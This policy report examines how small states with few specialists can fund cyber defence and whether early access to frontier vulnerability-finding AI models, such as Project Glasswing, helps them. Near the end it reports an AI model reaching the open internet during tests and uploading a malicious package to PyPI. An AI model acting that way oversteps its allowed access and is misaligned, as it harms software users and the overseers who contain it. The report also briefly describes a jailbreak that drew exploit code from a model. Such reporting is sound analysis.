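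The reserve has €36 million, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA takes charge of new EU Cybersecurity Reserve operations*. If a country doesn't need all the emergency help set aside for it, the companies can do preventive work instead, such as testing its systems. This is sensible for a government that might otherwise pay for help it never uses. But ENISA doesn't reveal who has used the reserve or what they received, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*. Outsiders therefore can't judge how quickly help arrives or how good it is.

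Pacific governments can ask Australia for help. *Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology*, a page from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), describes A$26.2 million for rapid-response teams of officials and private specialists, who go to Pacific countries when their governments ask. Another A$16.7 million pays for longer-term work, such as finding equipment that no longer gets updates.

DFAT doesn't publish arrival times, but in Palau, Australian experts helped to restore the hospital within two or three days. A team from US Cyber Command was on site later to collect evidence. Australia had already checked key parts of Palau's network for vulnerabilities and provided a private-sector adviser after the attacks of early 2024, according to DFAT's *Capacity Building*. Helpers who already know a network can start work much sooner than those who must first learn its layout.

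Regional networks mostly share warnings, training and contacts. The Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network connects government specialists across the region, and the Organization of American States runs a network of response teams in the Americas. This help is valuable to a CERT with three people, but it doesn't include staff to cover nights.

The World Bank's cybersecurity trust fund, set up in 2021, supports developing countries with assessments, advice and training. A government can use that support to plan a CERT or prepare a larger project, but shouldn't expect the fund to provide emergency help during an attack.

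Donors' own reviews are more informative about how projects run than about whether they prevent attacks. The UK government's *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (21/22)* recommended fewer projects, clearer aims and a new way to monitor results. Australia spent A$71.9 million on 156 projects in 24 countries between 2016 and 2024, an average of about A$460,000 per project and A$3 million per country. Its Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade has since refocused the programme on more targeted and lasting work.

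Spreading money this thinly can use up a small team's time. If three donors each send consultants to write an assessment, the same two officials may have to attend every interview. DFAT's *Cyber and critical tech cooperation* reports 12 workshops on preparing for and responding to incidents in Southeast Asia in 2025 and 2026. A more useful measure would be whether the participants' governments patched faster or recovered sooner a year later.

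Donors can also cut aid for reasons unrelated to the recipient. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Britain cut the 2022–23 budget of its Global Cyber Programme from a planned £13.8 million to £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (22/23)*. The programme helped fund Shadowserver, whose free reports many national CERTs use.

US cuts have caused similar problems. In 2025 the US closed USAID, its main foreign aid agency, which had funded cyber projects. That September it stopped funding MS-ISAC, a centre that provided free warnings and security services to American state and local governments. MS-ISAC then began charging for membership, which is hardest on small towns. In April 2025, the US government extended the contract for running the global catalogue of vulnerabilities within a day of its expiry. Defenders everywhere use its reference numbers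 to identify the flaw a warning describes.

The US still supports cyber defence in some countries. PINA's *U.S strengthens Fiji’s cyber defences amid warnings over China-linked threats* (2026) describes a US grant to modernise Fiji's government technology in December 2025, support for its first national cybersecurity strategy in March 2026 and a national cyberattack exercise that April. Fiji matters to the US in its rivalry with China, which may help explain why it still gets support. A poor country with less strategic value may find it harder to replace what USAID used to pay for.

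### How to spend $500,000 a year

Suppose an island state has 1,000 government email accounts, 200 systems exposed to the internet and $500,000 a year for security. A specialist costs $40,000 a year. These figures and the prices below are invented, but they show how spending on one option leaves less for the others. The table lists the options in the order the government should fund them.

| Order | Item | Yearly cost |
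|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four specialists to list systems, disconnect what nobody needs, patch the rest and take turns on call | $160,000 |
| 2 | Second login checks for everyone, with physical keys for administrators | $10,000 |
| 3 | Offline backups and two recovery exercises | $70,000 |
| 4 | Separated networks | $50,000 |
| 5 | An outside company to watch alerts at night and at weekends | $80,000 |
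| 6 | A contract for emergency help after an attack | $50,000 |
| 7 | Cloud email | $72,000 |
| 8 | AI tools for testing systems and sorting alerts | $8,000 |

The specialists come first because almost everything else depends on them. If they cut the number of exposed systems from 200 to 80 and the exposure window from 43 days to 14, the expected number of break-ins in the earlier model, at five times the original attack rate, falls from 4.3 to about 0.6. The chance of at least one break-in is still 43%, which is why backups come before night-time monitoring.

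The government could hire six analysts to watch its network around the clock, but they would cost $240,000, almost half the budget. An outside company can spread the cost of its night staff over many clients. The company would still need to reach someone who can disconnect a server, so each of the four specialists would be on call one week in four and should be paid extra for it.

Local circumstances could change the order. If the government runs an old email server that anyone can reach from the internet, moving email to the cloud should come much earlier. AI tools come last because their findings create work for the same four people, who should first fix the problems they already know about. With only $250,000, the government could still afford the first three items and the AI tools. It could also use free address filtering and Shadowserver's reports from the start.

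Donor money is best for one-off costs, such as new network equipment or the move to cloud email. The government should pay salaries and renewals from its own budget, so that a cut in British or American aid doesn't leave it without staff. It should also arrange emergency help in advance by agreeing whom to call, which systems foreign specialists may enter and who can give permission, and by keeping a printed network diagram ready for them.

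## Why give defenders a frontier model first?

Anyone can buy any item in the island state's budget, but some developers have offered the AI models that are best at finding vulnerabilities only to chosen defenders. These defenders have early access, which means they can use a frontier model before the general public can, or with fewer restrictions.

The best-known programme, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave the participants access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public, with up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access.

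A health ministry in a poor country is unlikely to be among the first defenders to get a frontier model. Anyone arguing for early access therefore has to explain why that ministry would be safer if Apple and Microsoft had the model first.

### From one model to a head start

Attackers and defenders need the same skill to find a vulnerability. If a model scans a mail server's code and finds that a very long address crashes the program, a developer can repair the flaw and a criminal can exploit it. Anthropic points out that only a few experts used to have this skill, so many flaws remained in software for years. Frontier models have made it much cheaper to find and exploit them.

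Withholding a frontier model would do little to delay the spread of its abilities, because other companies train similar models and open-weight models follow later. Defenders would be unprepared when attackers got an equal model from somewhere else. Releasing the model to everyone at once would favour attackers, who can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders still have to write a patch and install it on every affected machine.

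Early access is meant to avoid both problems. Defenders get the model first and use the head start to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equal capability.

Giving defenders a frontier model first only works if they find the same flaws attackers would later have found. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, defenders find and fix 200, and the attackers' model would later have found 200 of the original 1,000. If the two searches were independent, only about 40 flaws would turn up in both, leaving attackers with about 160. If similar models tend to find the same flaws, defenders fix far more of the ones attackers would have found.

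Nobody seems to have measured this overlap. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the flaws the company had reported were duplicates of its own other findings. This suggests that similar models may often find flaws in the same places, although two reports can also describe one flaw in different ways.

### Who should get which model?

In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon build on a May 2025 report in which they coined the term "differential access" for controlling who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The 2025 report sets out three approaches, which become stricter as models become more dangerous.

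| Approach | When it fits | Who gets the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities, such as those open-weight models already have | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little control over misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk capabilities | Trusted defenders get more, everyone else gets a restricted version | Vetting is slow and can favour rich organisations |
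| Deny by Default | The highest-risk capabilities, such as giving petty criminals the skills of a state | A few closely monitored defenders | Most defenders are unprepared if someone steals or copies the model |

To choose between them, a developer first rates the model's skill at different cyber tasks. The 2025 report uses a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The scale runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's overall rating is its highest score on any task, so a model that scores 2 on one task and 5 on another counts as a 5.

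The developer then sets a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source software, and looks for the defenders who can best achieve it. It judges defenders on how much damage an attack on them would do to others (criticality) and how well they can protect and use the model (maturity). Makers of operating systems score high on both. Many power and water companies are critical but short of expertise, so they need help as well as access. Independent security researchers are less critical but can find flaws that affect everyone.

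A government with a limited budget would often do badly on security maturity. Its population register is certainly critical, but the 2025 report recommends giving advanced capabilities only to organisations with reasonable security, because attackers could otherwise reach the model through them. One of the report's sample schemes would suit such a government better. In that scheme, the operator keeps tight control of the model and uses it to test other organisations' networks. A ministry would get a list of its weaknesses without having to protect the model.

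Another scheme, a small "rapid response force" of major suppliers, closely resembles Glasswing. Ee and Kraprayoon note that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which they had in mind as examples in 2025, became Glasswing partners. But by June 2026 they thought giving access to a trusted few would waste the head start unless somebody also helped everyone else.

Ee and Kraprayoon call for a government-backed effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Governments would decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. Ee and Kraprayoon's example is a US health research programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals. The developers can test the tools on simulated hospitals first, so that a bad patch doesn't shut down a real one. Ee and Kraprayoon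 also want this help to reach allied countries.

The vaccine analogy doesn't prove that such a programme would reduce break-ins. But the programme would address the shortage of specialists, which access to a better model would not.

### Is the head start long enough?

For early access to work fully, defenders have to finish three jobs before attackers catch up:

**time to find + time to fix + time to install < head start**

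Suppose a model takes half a month to find a flaw in a popular mail server, the developers take two months to write and test a patch, and government offices take five months to install it. The whole process would take 7.5 months, so a six-month head start would be 1.5 months too short.

| Change to the example | Total time | Shorter than six months? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 months | No |
| The model finds the flaw instantly | 7 months | No |
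| Developers write the patch in half a month | 6 months | No |
| Offices install the patch in 43 days | About 3.9 months | Yes |

A faster model barely helps, because finding the flaw was already the shortest step. Speeding up installation helps most, and installation is also the step a government can do most about. The 43 days in the last row is Verizon's median.

However, a median doesn't show how long the slowest offices take. Suppose half of the remaining unpatched systems get the patch every 43 days. In the example, the patch comes out after 2.5 months, leaving 3.5 months of the head start. When the head start ends, about 18% of systems would still be unpatched. That is about 36 of the 200 systems in the earlier exposure model, and attackers may need only one of them.

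The head start helps even if the offices miss the deadline. If both sides got the model on the same day and attackers found the flaw immediately, the offices would be exposed for 7.5 months. With a six-month head start, they would be exposed for 1.5 months.

But this assumes attackers learn nothing from the patch, and the Auto Exploit experiment showed they can learn a lot. In the example, the patch comes out after 2.5 months and attackers could start work then, so offices that take five months to install it are exposed for all five. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase in the months after Mythos Preview was announced.

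Early access could harm an office that never installs updates, because patches would alert attackers to flaws they might otherwise have missed for years. The best reply is that attackers with an equal model would have found many of those flaws anyway, and that five months of exposure is still better than 7.5.

Developers can reduce the risk by publishing fewer details. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the usual convention of publishing a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner. The delay helps offices that patch within 45 days. But with open-source software, anyone can read the changed code on the day of the patch, and going by Verizon's median, nearly half of fixes would take longer than 43 days anyway.

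The length of the head start is also uncertain. Ee and Kraprayoon wrote in June that open-weight models had tended to trail the frontier by about eight months. A lag of that length, counted from the start of Glasswing, would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview in early December 2026. The mail server's 7.5 months would fit within the eight with only two weeks to spare.

This estimate is an extrapolation from past trends, so it can't give a date for a particular skill. Attackers could also catch up if a rival developer released an equal model with weak safeguards, or if someone stole a model or trained another one on its answers. Anthropic has since released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with its riskier cyber uses blocked. An attacker who got around those blocks wouldn't have to wait for an open-weight model.

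A short head start is better than none, and developers can offer a new one with each more capable model. But defenders would then face a series of deadlines, and any flaws left unfixed at one deadline would add to their work before the next.

### Your own systems or everyone's software?

A government can benefit from early access when it uses the model to scan its own systems, or when suppliers use the model to repair software that many governments run.

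The direct benefit is largest for software that nobody else uses, such as a country's own customs program. A better model may produce fewer false alarms, but it may also find too many real flaws for a team of four to repair.

Suppliers can spread that work over all their users. If a company spends 100 hours fixing a mail server that 50,000 organisations use, the work comes to about seven seconds per organisation. A government that spends 100 hours fixing its own customs program has no other users to spread the work over.

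DHIS2 matters far more to poorer countries than to rich ones. Health ministries in dozens of countries use this open-source program to track vaccinations, diseases and clinics. Anthropic (2026) includes a DHIS2 flaw in its public record of vulnerabilities found by Claude models. The flaw could let someone insert their own commands into a database query. Once the developers release a fix, every ministry can install it without access to Mythos or staff who could find the flaw.

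The indirect benefit therefore probably matters more to most small states. They run much the same operating systems, browsers and web servers as everyone else, but have few people to examine them. This benefit also doesn't depend on a developer admitting the government to its programme.

Besides issuing patches, suppliers can build a frontier model into security products that organisations already use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes plans to do this with Mythos Preview's successor. A customer would get an alert or a suggested patch but could not give the model other instructions. This could suit the island state's outside monitoring company, which could use the model for many clients at once.

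Still, none of this helps with systems that no longer get updates or that someone has set up badly, as the Flemish municipalities' supplier did.

### What the models can do

Tests of Mythos Preview support the first step in the argument, that one model can be good at both finding flaws and attacking. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model on two cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both.

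This requires the model to link many steps together, as it does in ARTEX, not just find one flaw in a piece of code. However, completing a simulation doesn't show how reliably the model would succeed against a real network with people defending it.

Mozilla's results are better evidence of what defenders can gain. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox's maintainers judged these flaws worth fixing, which is more convincing than a model's own count. But some of the increase may come from searching more code or spending more on the search.

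Models have also improved quickly on standard tests. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Mythos Preview had the best results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two tests of turning flaws into working attacks, although Anthropic supported the development of both.

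Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 by August, so the spring test results are better read as a minimum for what the best models can do now. If open-weight models catch up, attackers will have the kind of capability seen in those tests.

### What Glasswing found and fixed

By 22 May, about 50 Glasswing partners had already used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their software, according to Anthropic. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

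Outsiders can't count how many of the partners' flaws are now fixed. As Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without the fixes ever appearing in Anthropic's public record. That record covers only the open-source software that Anthropic scans itself. These were its totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
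| Found by Claude models, mostly unchecked | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of everything the models had found.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an even lower count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. Garrity found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Cornelißen explains that Anthropic's total of 629 is higher because it includes every flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released fix, whether or not the ledger marks it as fixed.

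The choice of number matters most when judging progress. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticises Anthropic for recording only 15 more fixes between September and November. But in September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched another 208 in about two months, so the ledger's 15 probably makes the pace look much slower than it was.

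Even the faster pace is far too slow to clear the backlog during a head start of six or eight months. On 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. At 104 patches a month, maintainers would need about three and a half years to patch them all, even if Anthropic stopped reporting new ones. Some of those reports will turn out to be wrong, and maintainers should fix the worst flaws first, so the danger could fall faster than the number of unpatched flaws.

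In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That average may leave out flaws still waiting for a patch. The time to fix also depends on how many reports arrive together. A project that can fix 20 flaws a month needs five months to fix 100 reported at once, even if it could fix any one of them quickly.

It is also unclear how many of the remaining reports describe real, serious flaws. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Anthropic also counts a finding as real if someone had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. In September, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. That gap makes it harder for maintainers to decide which flaws to fix first.

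Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, had an even worse experience with a later batch of 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 covered in VulnCheck's review, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still needed a decision. Serious flaws may be unusually hard to find in a program as well tested as curl, so its results don't necessarily apply to the other 679 projects.

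VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers ignore most known vulnerabilities. The low number could mean that these flaws were never very useful to attackers, or that early access let defenders fix them in time.

Break-ins would be a better measure. Researchers could compare attacks on programs that Glasswing partners scanned early with attacks on similar programs scanned later, but no such comparison seems to exist. When it announced further help for defenders on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

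### Leaks and unfair choices

Every organisation with early access gives attackers another possible way in. An employee could misuse the model, or a criminal could steal an employee's password. Developers make mistakes too. Fortune (2026) reports that in March, Anthropic accidentally published a draft blog post describing Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The leak exposed company documents, not the model, but it gave rivals and intelligence services an early idea of what Anthropic had built.

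A stolen password is much less serious than stolen model parameters. Partners use Mythos through Anthropic or large cloud companies, so Anthropic can close an account that an attacker has taken over, but it could not take back a stolen copy of the parameters. Keeping the model on a few well-guarded computers therefore removes much of the risk of letting more defenders use it.

Anthropic can reduce the risk further by limiting what users receive. Its Claude Security service lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and returns a description of each flaw with a suggested fix, but customers can't ask Mythos 5 to write an attack. This protection is imperfect because a description of a flaw is also useful to an attacker. Anyone can copy an open-source program, so Anthropic would need a way to detect customers who scan other people's software to find targets.

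Early access also lets a private company decide who gets protection first. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that early access divides organisations into "haves and have-nots" and makes a developer's claims about its model harder to check. The first Glasswing partners were mostly large American companies. Some, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access may give them an advantage over competitors.

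It makes sense to start with large suppliers because fixing their products protects many other people. A poor government that uses Windows gains more from Microsoft having the model than from most other choices Anthropic could make. That reasoning doesn't apply to a tax program from a small local company, which might be just as important to the country but would never make a list of the world's most important software.

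Admitting more organisations would help, but in June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. It also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for general release. By August it thought its safeguards allowed wider use through products like Claude Security. Where developers still have to choose who gets access, they could make the process fairer by publishing their criteria and letting an outside body review refusals, though a foreign government could still restrict whom they serve.

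### Too many reports for too few maintainers

Open-source maintainers have the strongest complaint about early access, because it creates work that many of them do for free. In May, some asked Anthropic to slow down. On 26 October, curl began requiring people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, because its maintainers could no longer handle so many private reports. This saves them time but lets attackers read about those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

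Slowing down also carries a risk, because an unreported flaw remains in the software and attackers may find it once their models improve. Anthropic instead offers maintainers more AI. Its free OSS Scanner, launched in October, checks projects whose maintainers request it, and a fund announced in August offers $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. The credits pay for the use of Claude, which can suggest patches and sort reports, but they don't pay volunteers for their time, and someone who knows the program still has to decide whether a patch is safe. Glasswing's original donations of $4 million to open-source security organisations were much smaller, but those organisations could spend the money on people.

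Paid staff can repair their own code much faster than volunteers can repair open-source code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, organisations used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had patched less than a third as many from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code without waiting for volunteers.

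Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them also seems to help. Cornelißen's own project used AI to find 120 flaws in 15 open-source programs. It checked each flaw and attached a reproducible demonstration before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The project is tiny compared with Anthropic's, and these are its own figures, but they suggest that maintainers will act on reports they can trust.

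Governments that depend on a program can also help pay for its maintenance. If twelve health ministries that use DHIS2 each contributed $10,000 a year, they would have $120,000, which in many countries would pay more than one developer to check reports and write patches. Each ministry would spend a quarter of what the island state pays for one specialist.

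## Which governments have had early access, and on what terms?

For the first eight weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only two governments, those of the United States and the United Kingdom. The other users were about 50 organisations, most of them American, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. By December 2026, security teams could apply online for later versions of the model, and OpenAI had its own access programme for vetted defenders. But nearly all the publicly known users were still in rich countries.

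### Access to Mythos from April to November

Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that two weeks after Mythos Preview launched, some US agencies were using it, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American banks and power plants defend themselves, did not have access.

European institutions had no access. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU countries demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, according to The Next Web.

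On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It has not published a full list, so what is known comes from official confirmations and press reports.

| Government or body | What is publicly known about its access |
|---|---|
| United States | Some federal agencies from April |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute from April |
| Australia | Government and private organisations, confirmed in June |
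| EU | ENISA, confirmed in September |
| NATO | Reported by the Financial Times in June |
| France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan, South Korea | Reported by the Financial Times in June, without saying which organisations |

The governments of the countries in the last row may not have access themselves. Most Glasswing members are companies, so a Spanish bank could have the model while the Spanish government does not.

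A week after the expansion, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, and three days later a US government order interrupted access to it. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its code-scanning service for businesses. On 6 October it extended its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only less capable models, to Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 followed in November.

ENISA waited more than three months for access after Anthropic offered it. The offer followed a meeting with the European Commission on 29 May, but the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The EU's preparations therefore caused some of the delay, and the US order may have added to it. A small state would need to make similar arrangements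 with far fewer people.

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which version ENISA has. Testing a model doesn't protect anyone's network until ENISA or its members use the results to fix something.

### Which states are missing?

None of the publicly named countries is in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South-East Asia or the Pacific islands. India is the only named country that isn't high-income. At least four countries in the June expansion remain unnamed, but two of those could be the US and the UK.

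How Anthropic chose its partners helps explain the pattern. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. All the Pacific island states together have far fewer residents than that. A company or non-profit whose software dozens of health ministries use would have a much better claim to early access than any of the ministries.

Some of the missing states may have gained access through the October programme, since approved organisations don't have to announce their approval. News of the wider access has reached these states. In August, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) described the new routes.

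### OpenAI checks the user

OpenAI started earlier than Anthropic and admitted more people. It announced its programme on 5 February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The company verifies users' identities and monitors what they do. Approved defenders get a model with fewer restrictions than the one available to everyone else. In April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

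This should suit small states better, because a CERT can prove who it is without being important to 100 million people. But OpenAI also approached rich governments first. In late April it began briefing members of the Five Eyes to get them vetted and signed up, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). On 30 April it promised to open the programme to governments "at every level". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* lists those levels as federal, state and local, which suggests that OpenAI mainly had American governments in mind.

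The EU seems to have got OpenAI's models sooner than Anthropic's. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, compared with five months for Mythos. This overstates the difference, because OpenAI released Astra to the public and Anthropic has never released Mythos publicly. However, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA also received GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised cyber model, before it got Mythos 5.

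### What a government has to accept

An organisation applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program once for all its staff. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, the organisation must give details of itself and the person applying, describe its security work, and attest that it has the security controls required for the level of access it wants. There are three levels, and independent researchers can get only the defensive one. Applicants also need a paid account.

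A three-person CERT can easily describe its work, but the attestation may be harder, because an office that doesn't know all its own systems would struggle to vouch for their security.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to partners for defensive work only. In June a spokesperson described access as "tightly scoped" to organisations that defend critical infrastructure or build or run systems in core sectors, according to iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia*. By that description, a government team that runs a population register might qualify, but one that runs a tourism website probably wouldn't.

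By default, Anthropic keeps users' inputs to Mythos and its outputs for 30 days to look for misuse. If a government uses Mythos to scan its customs software, a foreign company therefore holds a list of the software's unpatched flaws for a month. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative, in which automated monitoring would run on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. The government would then hold the list itself, but it would have to run and protect the storage.

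### What $100,000 in credits buys

Anthropic charges by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $40 per million output tokens, which it writes. That is 68% less than Mythos Preview cost in April. At these prices, $100,000 buys 12.5 billion input tokens or 2.5 billion output tokens.

Suppose a piece of government software has 500,000 lines of code, at ten tokens a line. Reading all of it ten times would take the model 50 million input tokens, and writing notes, tests and reports might take five million output tokens. Real reviews could use far more or far less.

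| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of one review | Reviews for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | $25 / $125 | $1,875 | 53 |
| Mythos 5.2, current price | $8 / $40 | $600 | 166 |
| Opus 4.8, a public model, mid-2026 | $5 / $25 | $375 | 266 |

In mid-2026, Anthropic offered American state, local, tribal and territorial governments a total of up to $15 million in credits, with up to $100,000 for each of the smaller ones (StateScoop, *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*). The credits pay for public models such as Opus 4.8 rather than Mythos, despite the title of GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). StateScoop reports that the programme is separate from Glasswing.

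The offer was for US governments only. Guam, a US territory, could apply, but neighbouring Palau, an independent country, presumably couldn't.

Few small states could use the whole $100,000. Suppose the island state from the earlier budget has ten programs of its own and reviews each with Mythos 5.2. Using the model for all ten reviews costs $6,000. If each review produces 20 reports and a specialist needs two hours to check each one, the checking takes 400 hours, or more than 13 weeks of one specialist's productive time. That costs about $10,000 in salary, before any repairs. The same $100,000 in cash would employ two and a half specialists for a year.

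Anthropic says one state's security team used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities in a few hours. At the same rate, a specialist would need nearly three weeks to check them. StateScoop doesn't report how many the state has fixed. The programme also includes weekly training and support from Anthropic's engineers, which may help a short-staffed office more than the credits.

American governments have had other discounts too, so some of the lowest prices go to governments in one of the world's richest countries. In July, California agreed a 50% discount on Claude for its state departments, and its cities and counties get the same price and free training, according to the California Department of Technology's *California Expands AI Access Across State Government Through Anthropic Partnership* (2026). OpenAI has waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month for US federal,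 state, local and tribal governments, and halved their usage charges. Without a similar deal, a foreign government with 1,000 staff would pay $180,000 a year for licences, before usage charges.

### The interruption of June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of the same model. The order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was switching off both models for every customer because it couldn't reliably check who was a foreigner.

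| Date | Access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to a small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches it off for all customers |
| 26 June | The US allows its return to selected US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies |
| 30 June | The US lifts the controls, but Anthropic is still arranging access for foreign partners |
| 1 July | Anthropic announces that it has restored access, without giving a separate date for foreign partners |

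The order followed a report about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give US agencies earlier access to new models for testing.

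Most of this account comes from Anthropic, because the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. According to DW, the administration feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse such models. The administration did not explain how it would vet the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5.

The interruption was short, and the order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so partners could presumably have switched back to an older one. A government that uses Mythos to review old code can wait three weeks, but one that relies on it to sort alerts at night would lose part of its defence on a Friday evening, with no warning. Small states should therefore use restricted foreign models mainly for work that can wait, and keep a public or open-weight model ready for anything urgent.

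The order barred all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries. A second American supplier might not have helped much. That month, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Using both companies protects a government against an outage or price rise at one, but not against a US government decision that affects both.

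The US Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the restrictions back if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change, according to Cyber Security News (2026). In June, American customers lost access along with everyone else, which gave the government a strong reason to settle the matter quickly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If developers build such checks, a future order could cut off only foreign users and last much longer.

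### What should a state with few specialists ask for?

Some people would keep access narrow for security. A ministry with two IT staff is unlikely to contain a model better than Anthropic, which doesn't always contain its own. In September, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code.

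A ministry that small loses little by not having the model, as long as someone who has it reports the flaws that affect the ministry. This didn't always happen in the spring, when no European institution could see the flaws Mythos had found in software that Europe depends on. If developers limit the model to a few users, they should share the findings much more widely, starting with whoever can repair the software.

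Another option is to align with a superpower. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) considers what a middle power could offer an American or Chinese AI company in return for access, such as public data, energy or preferential treatment. The next big advance will probably come from the US or China, which is a reason to stay close to one of them. But alignment doesn't guarantee access in a crisis, as Chatham House warned nine days before the US order.

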